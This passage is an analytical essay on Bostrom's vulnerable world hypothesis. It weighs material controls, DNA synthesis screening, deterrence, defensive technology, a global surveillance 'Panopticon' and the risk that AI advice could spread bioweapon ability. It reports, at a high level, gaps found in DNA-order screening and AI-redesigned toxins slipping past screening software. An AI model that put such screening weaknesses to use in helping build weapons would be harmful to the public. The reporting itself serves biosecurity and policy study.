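The estimate of how many people would use the weapon would have to be far more precise if a single use could kill everyone. Harris wrote in his diaries that he wanted to kill mankind, and he was prepared to die. Neither crime statistics nor surveys could reliably show whether eight people alive today feel the same way or none do.

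## Whether controls and defences could be enough

Since nobody can tell how many people would use a weapon that is easy to make, the best safeguards would work whatever the number. Bostrom lists four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world: restricting technology, changing people's motives, extremely effective policing, and effective global governance. He expects only limited help from the first two. He also denies that several narrower measures, such as controls on materials and the threat of punishment, are general solutions.

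Bostrom tests each partial measure alone against the whole range of vulnerabilities, and he can describe a technology that would defeat each one. But policing and global governance also fail this test individually, as he points out. He relies on the two together, and claims only that they would stabilize "most" vulnerabilities. A fair comparison would set that pair against all the partial measures combined.

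Controls and defences together could be quite strong if they failed independently. Suppose 8,000 would-be bombers have to get past four safeguards, and each safeguard stops 80 per cent of the people who reach it. Only about 13 bombers would get through. With easy nukes, however, the safeguards would mostly fail together, because nearly all of them depend on bomb materials being hard to get or suspicious to own.

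### Giving up a technology

Bostrom rules out a general halt to invention, but he favors giving up particular lines of research. His example is laser isotope separation, which uses lasers to pick out the kind of uranium that bombs need. It could allow enrichment in a smaller plant with less energy, which would remove some of the obstacles that keep bombs rare. He doubts that slightly cheaper nuclear power would justify removing them. The American nuclear regulator licensed a commercial laser enrichment plant in 2012. The plant was never built, for business reasons, but work on the process continued.

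Mirror life is a more encouraging case. Mirror bacteria would be built from mirror images of the molecules in natural organisms, and they might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in Science that nobody should make mirror bacteria. Some of the 38 had been working toward mirror cells and had stopped. But they had three advantages that the physicists of 1939 lacked: few laboratories had the skills, success was probably at least a decade away, and no large industry depended on mirror life.

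Researchers often say that if they don't develop something, somebody else will. Bostrom answers that if a scientist's work made no difference to when a discovery arrived, it would be a waste of money and should stop for that reason. If it does make a difference, stopping delays the discovery, and even a month's delay could matter if every month without a defense is dangerous. This answers the excuse well, but it only supports delay, because someone else may still make the discovery.

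### Restricting materials and equipment

Controls on materials have worked well against nuclear terrorism, since no group other than a state is believed ever to have had a nuclear weapon. The American bomb designer Ted Taylor told the writer John McPhee that a crude bomb would need plutonium oxide powder, high explosives and a few things from a hardware store. Nielsen, who retells the story, adds that nobody knows an easy way to make the powder and that an international treaty controls its distribution. Because the scarcity of one ingredient is enough to stop most people, the items from the hardware store don't need to be controlled.

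Bostrom agrees that such controls work very well against some threats, but argues that they do nothing if the ingredients are already everywhere when somebody has the dangerous idea, or if too much of the economy depends on those ingredients. This objection is decisive in the easy-nukes case, because he designed the weapon to have no scarce ingredient, but it gives little indication of how often real weapons will be like that.

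Synthetic DNA is probably the most important test. Many biologists now order genes from companies that make the DNA and post it, instead of copying the genes from samples. A company can compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. DNA synthesis is a chokepoint because most people have to go through it and relatively few firms control it. In 2019 Bostrom proposed having a few closely monitored providers make DNA as a service, instead of letting anybody buy a synthesis machine.

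Governments have been slow to require even the screening. A US framework issued in 2024 would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen their orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a replacement. British guidance from 2024 is voluntary. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would legally require screening, but the European Parliament and the member states still have to approve it.

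Tests have also found large gaps in companies' screening. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 providers, and 36 of them sent the fragments, according to results released in 2024. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists reported in Science that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software often missed them. After the team worked with the software's makers on a patch, the programs caught about 97 per cent of the redesigned sequences most likely to work. The team tested only the software and did not make the toxins.

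The two results show different problems. Software makers can patch a gap once they know about it, and in this case they did so before publication. But a customer needs only one careless provider, so good screening at most companies gives limited protection if others do none. Machines that make DNA on a laboratory bench could let some people avoid the companies. A law that covered every provider and machine would help a great deal, but only if other countries had one too. Even then, it would not stop someone who could grow a dangerous organism from a natural sample.

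### Deterrence and motives

Bostrom supports deterring attackers, but says that for a destructive enough technology, deterrence would be inadequate even if every attacker were certain to be caught. That follows almost directly from his definition of the apocalyptic residual, but the definition doesn't settle how many people belong to it. Extortionists want to live to spend the money, and many political groups want to survive and govern. The threat of punishment could therefore deter many people with the motives Bostrom lists, even if it had no effect on the suicidal.

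Hijackings of American airliners fell from more than two dozen in 1972, the year after D. B. Cooper's, to a handful in 1973, when deterrence and physical controls arrived together. Early that year, US airports began searching every passenger, and Cuba, where many hijackers had fled, agreed to punish them or send them back. The effects of the two measures are hard to separate. Neither would work as well against easy nukes, because hijackers had to walk through an airport and usually hoped to escape alive.

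Preventing disaster by changing people's motives is harder. If one user can end civilization, reducing the number of willing people helps only if that number falls to zero and stays there, at least until a defense is ready. Bostrom thinks greater altruism would also do little against harm that people cause for small private gains. Raising the saving needed to tempt them from 1 to 2 per cent of their income would prevent disaster only if the actual saving fell between those figures.

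Motives matter more while only a few people can use a technology. The United States already requires institutions that handle dangerous pathogens to assess whether employees are suitable. Bostrom argues that someone can look for a country with laxer rules, and that the checks concentrate on samples of microbes when information and techniques are becoming the greater concern. The checks can also miss dangerous people. Bruce Ivins, the suspect in the anthrax letters, had worked with anthrax at an Army laboratory for years. Still, a check that keeps out half of the dangerous applicants for five years could be worth having if that is long enough to develop a vaccine.

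### Getting the defense first

Delaying a dangerous technology helps only if somebody uses the extra time. Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that protection arrives first or at least soon after. For example, he would have researchers hesitate before improving DNA synthesis machines but push ahead with ways to detect disease outbreaks and secret weapons programs.

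The principle can work even if people will eventually invent every possible technology, because the timing still matters. Suppose a weapon arrives in 2040 and its defense in 2060. If there is a 5 per cent chance of devastation in each year between them, the world has about a 36 per cent chance of avoiding it. Delaying the weapon by ten years and bringing the defense forward by five would cut the gap to five years and raise that chance to about 77 per cent.

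Once people have the defence, the vulnerability closes, but it can open again. Vaccination wiped out smallpox by 1980, and because countries then stopped vaccinating, most people alive today have no protection against it. Losing the dangerous technology is even less reliable, because, as Bostrom notes, a society could forget how to build nuclear bombs and still have a large stock of old ones.

He thinks differential development is not a solution by itself when defenses are much harder to develop than weapons, or when attackers would have the advantage even with the best possible technology. He suspects there may be no technology that can protect against nuclear explosions. Neither point rules out the approach for pathogens, against which people already have vaccines, masks and air filters.

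Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has made the best-known recent case for building defenses. Fortune (2023) describes his essay "My techno-optimism" as a 10,000-word response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin shares Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology in general, but wants people to favor technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) explains that the "d" stands for decentralized, democratic, differential and defensive. He counts open-source vaccines and a growing interest in clean indoor air among the signs of progress over the previous year.

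Buterin differs from Bostrom in wanting decentralized defenses, which spread power out. He compares his ideal to democratic Switzerland rather than to medieval lords in their castles. An air filter protects people without anyone watching them, whereas a system for finding secret laboratories gives considerable power to whoever runs it. If defenses like filters were good enough, people could survive some dangerous technologies without leaving the semi-anarchic default condition, which would count directly against the hypothesis.

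Buterin's 2023 essay also argues that when one generation of technology causes a problem, the next has tended to fix it, provided people make the effort. Smog and the ozone hole support this, but both developed over decades, and plenty of people were alive to fix them. A weapon that killed billions on its first use would leave neither that much time nor as many people to respond. Defences against it would have to be in place beforehand, and few people will pay for them before they have seen the harm.

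Nielsen thinks both Bostrom and Buterin leave a gap here. Much of safety is a public good, meaning that people benefit from it whether or not they paid, so markets supply too little of it. A company that prevents a pandemic, for example, can't charge everyone who benefits. Nielsen suggests taxes on technologies that harm other people, and new financial instruments that reward protective work. But a tax is easiest to set after the harm has happened, and in this case the harm hasn't happened yet and may never happen.

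### What happens when both sides spend more

Defenders may also do better by spending more, even if attackers match them. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines when this is true. It treats the expected success of an attack as a function F(A, D), where A is the attacker's investment and D is the defender's, and analyses how F changes as A and D grow in the same proportion.

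One of their models concerns software. A program has N unknown flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them separately. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only those that the defender has missed. If the attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds D, the expected number of usable flaws is

A × (N − D) / N

Suppose there are 100 flaws. If each side finds 10, the attacker can expect 9 usable ones. If each finds 50, the number rises to 25. But if each finds 90, it falls back to 9, and if each finds all 100, it is zero. More effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

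Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of invasions. When both sides have few troops, the attacker can concentrate on a gap in the line, as Germany did in 1940 when it went around France's Maginot Line fortifications. With enough troops, the defender can hold the whole front. The pattern appears when four conditions hold: fully protecting a point makes it safe, the defender can eventually fully protect every point, the attacker can find gaps before then, and the attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point.

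Missile defense probably does not meet these conditions. Suppose each incoming missile faces one interceptor with a 90 per cent chance of hitting it. If 10 missiles are fired, one will reach the target on average, and if 1,000 are fired, 100 will. Increased spending by both sides therefore helps the attacker, unless the defender can deploy so many interceptors that no missile gets past. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt this is possible, because the interceptors would get in one another's way.

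They leave pathogens and terrorism to future work, but easy nukes look more like the missile case. Each bomber has some chance of getting through, so more bombers would mean more explosions. Governments' greater spending would not help much either. They could spend trillions of dollars against people who had spent only a few, and still lose if no amount of money could make a city safe from a bomb inside it.

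Defence against pathogens is more promising, since a person breathing properly filtered air is protected however many attackers there are. But the margin for error is tiny if a single release can kill billions. In the software model with 100 flaws, when each side finds 99 of them, the attacker can still expect about one usable flaw. That would be excellent security against ordinary crime, but it could be inadequate against a weapon that needs to work only once.

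### Having a defense ready in time

Sotos (2018) argues in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* that a defense against a civilization-ending weapon has to reach people as well as be developed. He is answering the objection that no such weapon could stay dangerous for long because somebody would develop a defense. Unless people are vaccinated before a biological attack, someone has to detect the attack, identify the agent, and develop, test, manufacture, distribute and administer a remedy, perhaps in billions of doses, before the disease takes hold. If each of these seven steps had an independent 95 per cent chance of being finished in time, the chance of finishing all seven in time would be only about 70 per cent.

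The people in charge also have to make the right decision about using the defense. Sotos points out that an attacker could target that decision, for example by confusing a government about what is happening. He adds that an attack might not have to be very lethal if it broke essential services that a crowded world depends on.

Closing one vulnerability may not help for long if there are many. Sotos imagines a million possible biological attacks, each of which takes a year to counter. If they came one after another, some attack would be possible for a million years. This is a reason to prefer defenses that work against whole classes of threat. Filtration, for example, removes most airborne particles, whatever pathogen they carry, while a vaccine usually protects against one disease or a few related ones.

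Sotos also has a useful planning rule, which is that governments could ask when the chance of disaster will reach 1 per cent, rather than one half, and compare that with how long a defence would take to develop. If 10,000 people could end civilization and each had a one-in-ten-million chance per year of doing it, the risk would reach 1 per cent in about 10 years. That may not be enough time, since people have been trying for much longer to develop a vaccine against the common cold.

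### Hanson's doubts

This discussion assumes that the problem deserves special treatment. Hanson posted *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* on 16 November 2018, when Bostrom's paper was circulating but not yet published in a journal. He doubted that small groups were becoming more destructive, and also questioned whether stronger governance was the right lesson.

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Hanson worries that policy built around extreme scenarios will go wrong, just as lawyers say that "bad cases make bad law". One can imagine unlikely catastrophes that more governance would prevent and others that it would cause, and weighing them against each other may be very hard. Bostrom says almost nothing about the downsides of more governance because they are already well known. Hanson thinks anyone looking for new benefits of governance should look just as hard for new dangers.

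He also suspects that existing institutions handle extreme scenarios especially badly, and mentions policymakers' response to fears about nanotechnology. The history of DNA screening fits this worry. Screening is cheap and few people oppose it on principle, yet the US government missed its own deadline. If governments find that difficult, it is hard to be confident that they would run a worldwide system of preventive policing well.

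But the same weakness also affects partial remedies, since most of them depend on governments. Hanson concludes that people should prioritise improving governance, to get more of its benefits and fewer of its drawbacks. That is sensible, but it would help little if a black ball arrived before governance improved. His doubts are strongest against drastic measures taken now for a danger that nobody has identified, and weaker against measures such as cleaner air, which would be worth having even if no one ever attacked.

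### Four properties that decide the matter

Whether partial remedies are enough depends mainly on how common the technology's materials are, how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and how quickly a defense can work. Real nuclear weapons, easy nukes and Bostrom's "moderately easy bio-doom" differ in nearly all of these respects.

| | Real nuclear weapons | Easy nukes | Moderately easy bio-doom |
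| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Materials | Rare and under guard | In every home | Laboratory supplies, some of which governments could control |
| Preparation | Years, for a state | Hours or days | A year, for five people |
| Visibility | Large plants and mines | Almost none | Some, but much of it resembles ordinary research |
| Defense | Very limited | Probably none | Possible, but slow unless already in place |

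One favorable property can make up for several bad ones. There is little defense against a real nuclear explosion, but the scarcity of plutonium and enriched uranium has kept the bomb away from individuals. Easy nukes are hard to deal with because all four properties are unfavorable at once. Bostrom is probably right that partial remedies would fail in that case, but the strength of his general claim depends on how likely it is that some future technology will be equally bad in every respect.

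Preparation time matters even if the police are not especially good. Suppose they have a 5 per cent chance each week of noticing a plot. They would notice about 93 per cent of plots that take a year to prepare, but less than 1 per cent of those that take a day. But long preparation gives the police little help if the work looks innocent, because the weekly chance of noticing it may then be close to zero.

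Whether a defense is fast enough depends on the speed of the harm. If infections kept doubling every three days, 100 cases would become about 100 million in two months. Regulators authorized the first COVID-19 vaccines around eleven months after the virus's genome was published, which was very fast by earlier standards. Filters already installed in a building would work from the first day.

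## Surveillance and world governance as ways out

If a weapon is as easy to make and hide as an easy nuke, and nobody has a defense against it, the remaining option is to stop everyone who starts to make one. Bostrom thinks a *general* ability to survive such inventions would require nearly perfect preventive policing and strong global governance.

### Why some dangers need both

Some dangers require only one of the two changes, more surveillance or stronger world governance. In Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario, governments wouldn't have to watch anybody closely, because dangerous emissions take time to build up, courts can punish polluters afterwards, and it doesn't matter if a few get away with it. The difficulty is getting every country to take part. In his "runaway mob" scenario, a mob keeps growing by killing everyone it meets who refuses to join. If some invention made criminal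 gangs similarly good at growing, states might need far more surveillance to control them.

A pathogen that kills billions from one release could require both surveillance and world governance, since police would have to watch people closely and some governments might refuse to allow it.

Even together, the two changes would do little about Type-0 vulnerabilities, where the danger is an accident. If a world government's physicists miscalculated, the government would approve the fatal experiment, and the police would see no crime to prevent. Bostrom also concedes in a note that either change could make the world more vulnerable overall, for instance if leaders with great surveillance powers took more foolish risks.

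### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intensive policing could look like. The name comes from an eighteenth-century prison design by the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, in which a guard could watch any prisoner without the prisoner knowing when.

In Bostrom's version, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with microphones and multidirectional cameras. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI programs classify what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, the programs send the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", a vast office complex staffed day and night. A "freedom officer" there watches and listens, and can ask the wearer through the tag for an explanation or a better view. The officer can also send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Police may arrest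 the few people who carry on after repeated warnings.

People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them, which includes most buildings and vehicles. The system blurs intimate parts of the body, and it can hide faces and names until they are needed for an investigation. Software and human supervisors monitor the officers for abuse. Encryption would not protect plotters, because the cameras would record whatever they typed and read. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names as a reminder of how else a government might use the system.

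A system like this can only catch what it has been set up to recognize. That would be simple for easy nukes once the method was known, but the first person to discover some new weapon might do nothing that looked suspicious. While a recipe is still secret, anyone who learns to spot it also learns how to follow it. Bostrom suggests that 100 random citizens could watch each suspicious clip, with identities hidden, and that it would go to the authorities if at least ten of them thought it worth investigating. This might be a decent check on the officers, but it would be a terrible way to handle footage of someone assembling a bomb that anyone could copy.

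### What it would cost

Bostrom says that if the cost of surveillance fell to around US$140 per person per year, the authorities could monitor everyone on Earth for less than 1 per cent of world GDP, but he doesn't estimate the actual cost. Whether the percentage is correct depends on how one measures GDP. The table uses world output from the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), with populations of 7.8 billion in 2019 and 8.3 billion in 2026.

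| Year and measure | World output | Cost at $140 a person | Share of output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019, market exchange rates | $88.5 trillion | $1.09 trillion | 1.2 per cent |
| 2019, purchasing power | $140.6 trillion | $1.09 trillion | 0.8 per cent |
| 2026, market exchange rates | $126.3 trillion | $1.16 trillion | 0.9 per cent |
| 2026, purchasing power | $222.8 trillion | $1.16 trillion | 0.5 per cent |

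When the paper came out, the claim held only at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. It now also holds at market exchange rates, but only if the price is still $140. If the price had risen with American inflation, to about $180, the bill would again be around 1.2 per cent of output at market rates. The world could afford it either way, since governments spend more than twice as much on their armed forces.

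The staff could cost more than the cameras, and their cost depends heavily on how often the software raises an alarm. If each wearer sets off one alert a month and an officer needs five minutes to check it, the system needs an hour of checking per person per year, or about 4 million full-time officers. At $20,000 a year each, they add $10 per person to the bill. If each wearer sets off one alert a day, the system needs about 125 million officers, who cost about $300 per person, more than twice Bostrom's figure for the whole system.

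He thinks the system would plausibly save money at $140 a person, because it would nearly eliminate many crimes and so reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. This is believable for the United States, which spent roughly $900 a person on these in the late 2010s, but much less so for countries whose whole justice system costs far less than $140 a person.

The savings also depend on using the system against ordinary crime, which goes beyond what the hypothesis supports. A government that had justified the expense by promising less burglary could hardly restrict the cameras to detecting weapons of mass destruction.

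### A thousand innocents for every plotter

Bostrom expects a frightened public to accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every plotter. That figure is consistent with another policy he mentions, which is to detain anyone who, judging by unreliable indicators, has more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. If each detainee has at least a 1 per cent chance, there will be, on average, no more than 99 innocent detainees per plotter.

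Reaching even that standard would be very hard. Suppose one person in a million is a plotter, and a test catches every plotter but wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of innocent people. Among a million people, it would flag one plotter and about a thousand innocents. Worldwide, it would flag about 8 million innocents, compared with the roughly 11 million people in prison today. To flag only a hundred innocents per plotter, the test would have to wrongly flag no more than 0.01 per cent of innocents. If it also missed half the plotters, that limit would fall to 0.005 per cent. And if plotters were one in a hundred million, a test that caught all of them and wrongly flagged 0.01 per cent of innocents would flag 10,000 innocents per plotter.

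Continuous monitoring gives the software many chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flagged 0.01 per cent of the world's population each day, independently of other days, it would flag about 3.6 per cent, or around 300 million people, at least once in a year.

False alarms in the Panopticon would usually do less harm than these figures suggest, because the first response would be a question from an officer, not prison. A second check by the panel of 100 citizens would also help. If each citizen independently had a 5 per cent chance of finding an innocent clip suspicious, the chance that ten or more did so would be about 3 per cent, so a thousand innocents per plotter would fall to about 30. But if each had a 10 per cent chance, the panel would pass on more than half of the innocent clips and be nearly useless. With easy nukes, a great many innocent clips would look suspicious.

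The numbers improve most when fewer people have to be watched. Bostrom suggests that only "individuals of heightened concern" might have to wear tags, as an alternative to locking them up. The list of such people could be fairly short if a weapon required rare skills, but no short list is possible for a weapon that anybody can build. Righetti estimates that 89,000 or so people could engineer a virus, and a test with a 0.1 per cent error rate would wrongly flag about 89 of them.

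### The state that says no

Bostrom calls it "unacceptable" for even one country to lack effective controls against a pathogen that could kill billions. Voluntary agreement would be a poor way to get every country to comply. The United Nations has 193 members, and if each had an independent 99 per cent chance of running an effective system, the chance that all of them did would be about 14 per cent.

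Some countries would fail to tag everyone even if they agreed to. The poorest countries produce only a few hundred dollars per person, so someone else would have to pay for the tags. Some governments don't control all of their territory, and others might exempt their weapons scientists.

Bostrom says that other states would have grounds for complaint and that an effective global institution could compel every state to do its part, but he says little about how. Sanctions take years to work, if they work at all, and closing the border might not keep a pathogen in. That leaves force, possibly against a well-run democracy whose only offense was protecting its citizens' privacy. The United States could be such a country, since its constitution forbids unreasonable searches.

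The enforcer could be a single dominant superpower, and Bostrom notes that a country with so great an advantage would already amount to a weak form of global governance. The closest precedent, the American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949, is not encouraging. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, the United States did not impose it, and the Soviets tested a bomb three years later. A country that tried to become even more dominant would give its rivals a strong reason to stop it first, which could start the kind of war that global governance is supposed to prevent.

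### Building the system before anyone needs it

Bostrom doubts there would be time to build the Panopticon after a definite threat appeared. He imagines that a leading laboratory publishes a paper and, a week later, a blogger looking for readers explains how anybody could use the result to cause mass destruction. Governments might then have days or hours to respond, whereas the Panopticon would take many years to build, on top of the time needed to win political support. He thinks the available time could even be negative, if people denied the danger or if governments could not explain it without giving away the recipe.

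Treaties are slow too. Diplomats in Geneva took about twelve years to negotiate the Chemical Weapons Convention, finishing in 1992, and it came into force in 1997. Most governments would care much more about keeping foreign inspectors away from their police than they did about keeping chemical weapons.

So Bostrom suggests that it might be possible to build the means of intrusive surveillance in advance and leave them mostly unused.

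This is a good argument about sudden vulnerabilities. It is weaker if only specialists can use a weapon at first, because governments could watch the specialists and use the warning to prepare. It also assumes that a standby system would work when switched on. Software that tells bomb-makers from hobbyists has to be trained on footage of real people, so making the system reliable would probably require watching many people in advance.

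### A ready-made tool for tyrants

Bostrom quotes a 2013 warning by Julian Sanchez, who wrote about surveillance at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Sanchez imagined a government installing compulsory cameras in every home and, for many years, turning them on only with a warrant. He argued that the system would be hard to dismantle and too powerful if it fell to people who wanted to use it against the public. Bostrom accepts the point and calls such a system "turnkey totalitarianism".

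Something similar has happened with much cruder records. Before the Second World War, Dutch officials kept unusually thorough population registers for ordinary administrative purposes, and these included people's religion. The German occupiers used them to find Jews. About three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands died in the Holocaust, a far higher share than in Belgium or France, and historians usually cite the registers as one of several reasons.

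Bostrom gives two replies to the objection that surveillance and world governance could increase the risk of tyranny. A careful project to build them in calm times might reduce that risk, if the alternative was a reckless project in the middle of a crisis. Even if the risk did increase, protection from Type-1 vulnerabilities might justify the increase. The first reply assumes that a crisis would otherwise lead someone to build such a system, and that nobody would turn the careful version into something worse once the crisis came.

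The case for building a surveillance system depends on probabilities that nobody knows. Suppose a sudden Type-1 vulnerability has a 0.1 per cent chance of appearing each year, and a standing surveillance system has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of a tyrant taking it over. Over a century, the chance of the vulnerability appearing is about 10 per cent, and the chance of a tyrant taking over the system is about 39 per cent. If the two annual rates were reversed, building the system would look far more attractive.

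Survivors of easy nukes might rebuild, at least in part, but a world government with perfect surveillance might never lose power. Bostrom warns that if a bad enough ideology took over a world government, it could be "game over for political progress". By his stricter, existential standard, a permanent tyranny could be worse than the devastation the government was meant to prevent.

Most people would feel the effects well before that point. Bostrom mentions that people with unpopular beliefs or unusual ways of living could no longer protect themselves by staying anonymous, and that everybody might become more guarded and conventional if they thought everything they said was being recorded.

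### Whether states are the greater danger

Maxwell Tabarrok sets these drawbacks aside and argues that a world surveillance state would make catastrophe more likely, because states caused the events that came closest to Bostrom's threshold. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 per cent of the world's people, and his other examples include the Thirty Years' War, the Khmer Rouge, and the Soviet Union and Communist China. Some of his figures are too high or too simple. For example, he says the Khmer Rouge executed nearly 20 per cent of Cambodians, but hunger and disease caused a large part of the deaths under that regime. Still, many of the worst cases happened within a single country, where removing foreign rivals would not have helped the victims.

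He expects a world state to behave badly even if it sincerely wanted to prevent disasters. It could prevent them only while it stayed in power, so it would have reason to crush dissent, and he thinks at least 15 per cent of people would probably resent and resist it. He also expects it to hold back inventions that might strengthen its opponents, including some that would protect people, while developing dangerous ones for itself. Bostrom does suggest that a global authority might keep its own nuclear weapons in case a country tried to rebuild an arsenal.

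The historical record is strong evidence that governments with unchecked power can kill enormous numbers of people. It is little help in judging whether they are more dangerous than individuals with easy nukes, because no individual has ever had such a weapon. Several of Tabarrok's examples are also wars of conquest or wars between rival powers, which he acknowledges a world government might have prevented.

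Tabarrok is more convincing about incentives. Bostrom remarks that effective global governance would make the problem of a safe first strike "trivial" to solve, and Tabarrok answers that a government able to solve a problem won't necessarily do so. National governments already have the power to end wasteful farm subsidies, for example, but most keep paying them because a small group benefits and cares a great deal. He expects this to get worse in a world state, which could spread the cost of such favors over billions of people, none of whom would have much reason to object.

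Commenters on Tabarrok's essay said he had misread Bostrom, who analyzes surveillance and world government without recommending them all things considered. One added that "effective" governance may already mean governance that points in the right direction, and that someone could favor strong controls for a dangerous period without wanting them forever. Tabarrok admitted that some of his wording was sloppy, but he pointed to the paper's opening summary, where Bostrom writes that a general capacity to deal with such inventions "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance".

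The commenters are right about what Bostrom recommends, though his summary can easily give the other impression. But Tabarrok's main argument doesn't depend on this point. He claims that the system would fail even if preventing catastrophe were all that mattered, and defining the system as "effective" doesn't answer that claim. Somebody would have to show how to build a world authority that stayed effective, and Bostrom does not try to.

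Ćirković worries about a vicious circle in which surveillance gradually becomes totalitarian and the oppression turns more people into enemies of civilization. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after the astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. The mechanism is plausible, though a novel is not evidence of how often it happens. How much it matters depends on what share of attempts the police stop. If they stop 99 per cent, resentment would have to multiply the number of attackers a hundredfold to cancel the benefit, but if they stop only half, doubling the number is enough.

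In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) draw on securitization theory, which studies how describing something as a threat to survival makes exceptional measures seem legitimate. They argue that a threat is direct and looming, while a risk can be distant and uncertain. Treating every risk to humanity as a security matter could therefore, in their view, make exceptional measures spread everywhere. They also ask who would speak for "humanity", and fear that a "global security elite" would pursue its own interests in humanity's name.

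Ćirković thinks Hobson and Corry misunderstand Bostrom, whose measures would be only as severe as the threat required. That is a fair defense of the Panopticon as a response to bombs that are already going off, but it is harder to apply to a system on standby against weapons that nobody has invented. No one could tell whether dangerous inventions remained to be discovered, so there would be no obvious time to end the surveillance.

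### Surveillance with limits built in

Bostrom hopes that good design could reduce the danger. Under what he calls "structured transparency", several independent parties would have to approve the system's operation, and each decision-maker would see only the information they legitimately needed. Some of the tools for this exist. In 2010 the FBI caught two bank robbers by collecting more than 150,000 phone numbers from cell towers near several of their robberies and looking for one that appeared repeatedly. The computer scientists Aaron Segal, Bryan Ford and Joan Feigenbaum later designed a way to compare such lists while encrypted, so that investigators would learn only the numbers that appeared on all of them.

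Requiring permission from several parties can also be a strong safeguard. Suppose engineers split the key to the recordings among seven bodies, so that any five can open a feed. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, the chance that five or more are corrupt is about 0.02 per cent. But if each also has a 10 per cent chance of not answering in time, fewer than five will do so in about 2.6 per cent of emergencies. With 8,000 would-be bombers, about 200 would get through for that reason alone. Requiring fewer bodies to agree would reduce these failures but make abuse easier.

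The seven bodies would also have to stay independent of one another, and a dictator would presumably replace all of their members at once. If software scans every feed before a person sees it, whoever writes the list of suspicious activities has a great deal of power. They could add "holding a protest meeting" to the list without anyone breaking the encryption. Bostrom sees no fundamental barrier to a system that works well and somewhat resists misuse, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve it. He notes that even a perfectly run system might lead other governments to copy the cameras without the safeguards.

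Nielsen is "extremely hesitant" about the Panopticon and suspects there are other ways out, but he doesn't want to dismiss surveillance by reflex. He asks whether we could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would guarantee liberties at least as good as today's while detecting and suppressing catastrophic risks. By "provable" he means very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where they apply and robust practical safeguards elsewhere.

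He is interested partly because abuse has been rarer than he would have predicted in 2000. He writes that Apple has far more information about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, had about most of the people it watched, yet companies like Apple seem to have done relatively little harm to individuals. He wants to know why, though he does not offer these companies as a model. Part of the reason is surely that Apple cannot imprison anyone, courts can punish it, and its customers can buy another phone. People could not leave a compulsory worldwide system, and it might lack the other two protections as well.

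Most existing surveillance has had little outside oversight, has seldom divided the work among people with different motives, and has often faced no effective competition. Nielsen finds this encouraging because it leaves obvious improvements to try. Oversight and divided work look promising, but competition is harder to arrange, since he also describes surveillance as tending naturally toward monopoly. He leaves the design for later work. He mentions messaging apps like Signal as an example of an authority that really tries to put its users first, but Signal protects people largely by collecting almost no information about them, which a system for catching plotters could not do.

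## Whether AI makes mass destruction cheaper

The need for a remedy as drastic as the Panopticon depends partly on whether destructive power is spreading. AI is the main reason to think it might be. Advice from an AI model could enable ordinary people to make weapons that only experts can make now. In the formula for expected attacks, that would raise N, the number of empowered actors, and probably s, the chance that an attempt succeeds. This would be a Type-1 vulnerability only if one of those weapons could also devastate civilization.

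### Ability and motive

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known version of this argument in January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He starts from Joy's essay. Mass destruction takes both motive and ability, and Amodei suspects that the two are negatively correlated, because people with enough training to release a plague usually have a lot to lose. A "disturbed loner" can carry out a school shooting but not much more. Amodei fears that an AI model could guide the loner through the whole process of releasing a plague over weeks or months, much as technical support helps someone fix a computer.

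He writes that this "will break the correlation between ability and motive", which is stronger than saying that it could. But he is describing a world where everyone has a "genius" in their pocket, and he says only that such a genius *could* remove the barrier of expertise. His claim is therefore that if AI gives everyone a virologist's ability, people will no longer need a virologist's patience and training to have it.

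A hypothetical example shows why the correlation matters. Suppose 100,000 experts can make a certain weapon, and each has a one-in-ten-million chance of using it. The expected number of users is 0.01. If AI gives the same ability to 100 million people, each with a one-in-a-million chance of using the weapon, the expected number is 100. That is ten thousand times as high, because a thousand times as many people can make the weapon and each is ten times as likely to use it.

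Righetti's model of bioterrorism instead assumes that newly capable people would be less likely to attack than trained biologists. Nobody has good data to settle this. Amodei has a reasonable answer to the objection that some attackers, such as Bruce Ivins, were educated. If an attack takes great skill, everyone who succeeds will be skilled, even if skilled people are unusually peaceful.

Amodei thinks the best objection is that the people AI would empower might not want to use it for a biological attack. Such an attack could infect the attacker, would be hard to aim at particular victims, would take months of patience, and doesn't fit the military fantasies of many violent people. He adds that murderers follow fashions. Serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common later, though no new technology explains the change. He still calls this reluctance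 "very flimsy protection", because fashions change and some terrorists are very patient.

The need for patience is an important difference from the easiest nukes, which someone could build in an afternoon. It would probably deter many impulsive people, but not an organized group like Aum Shinrikyo.

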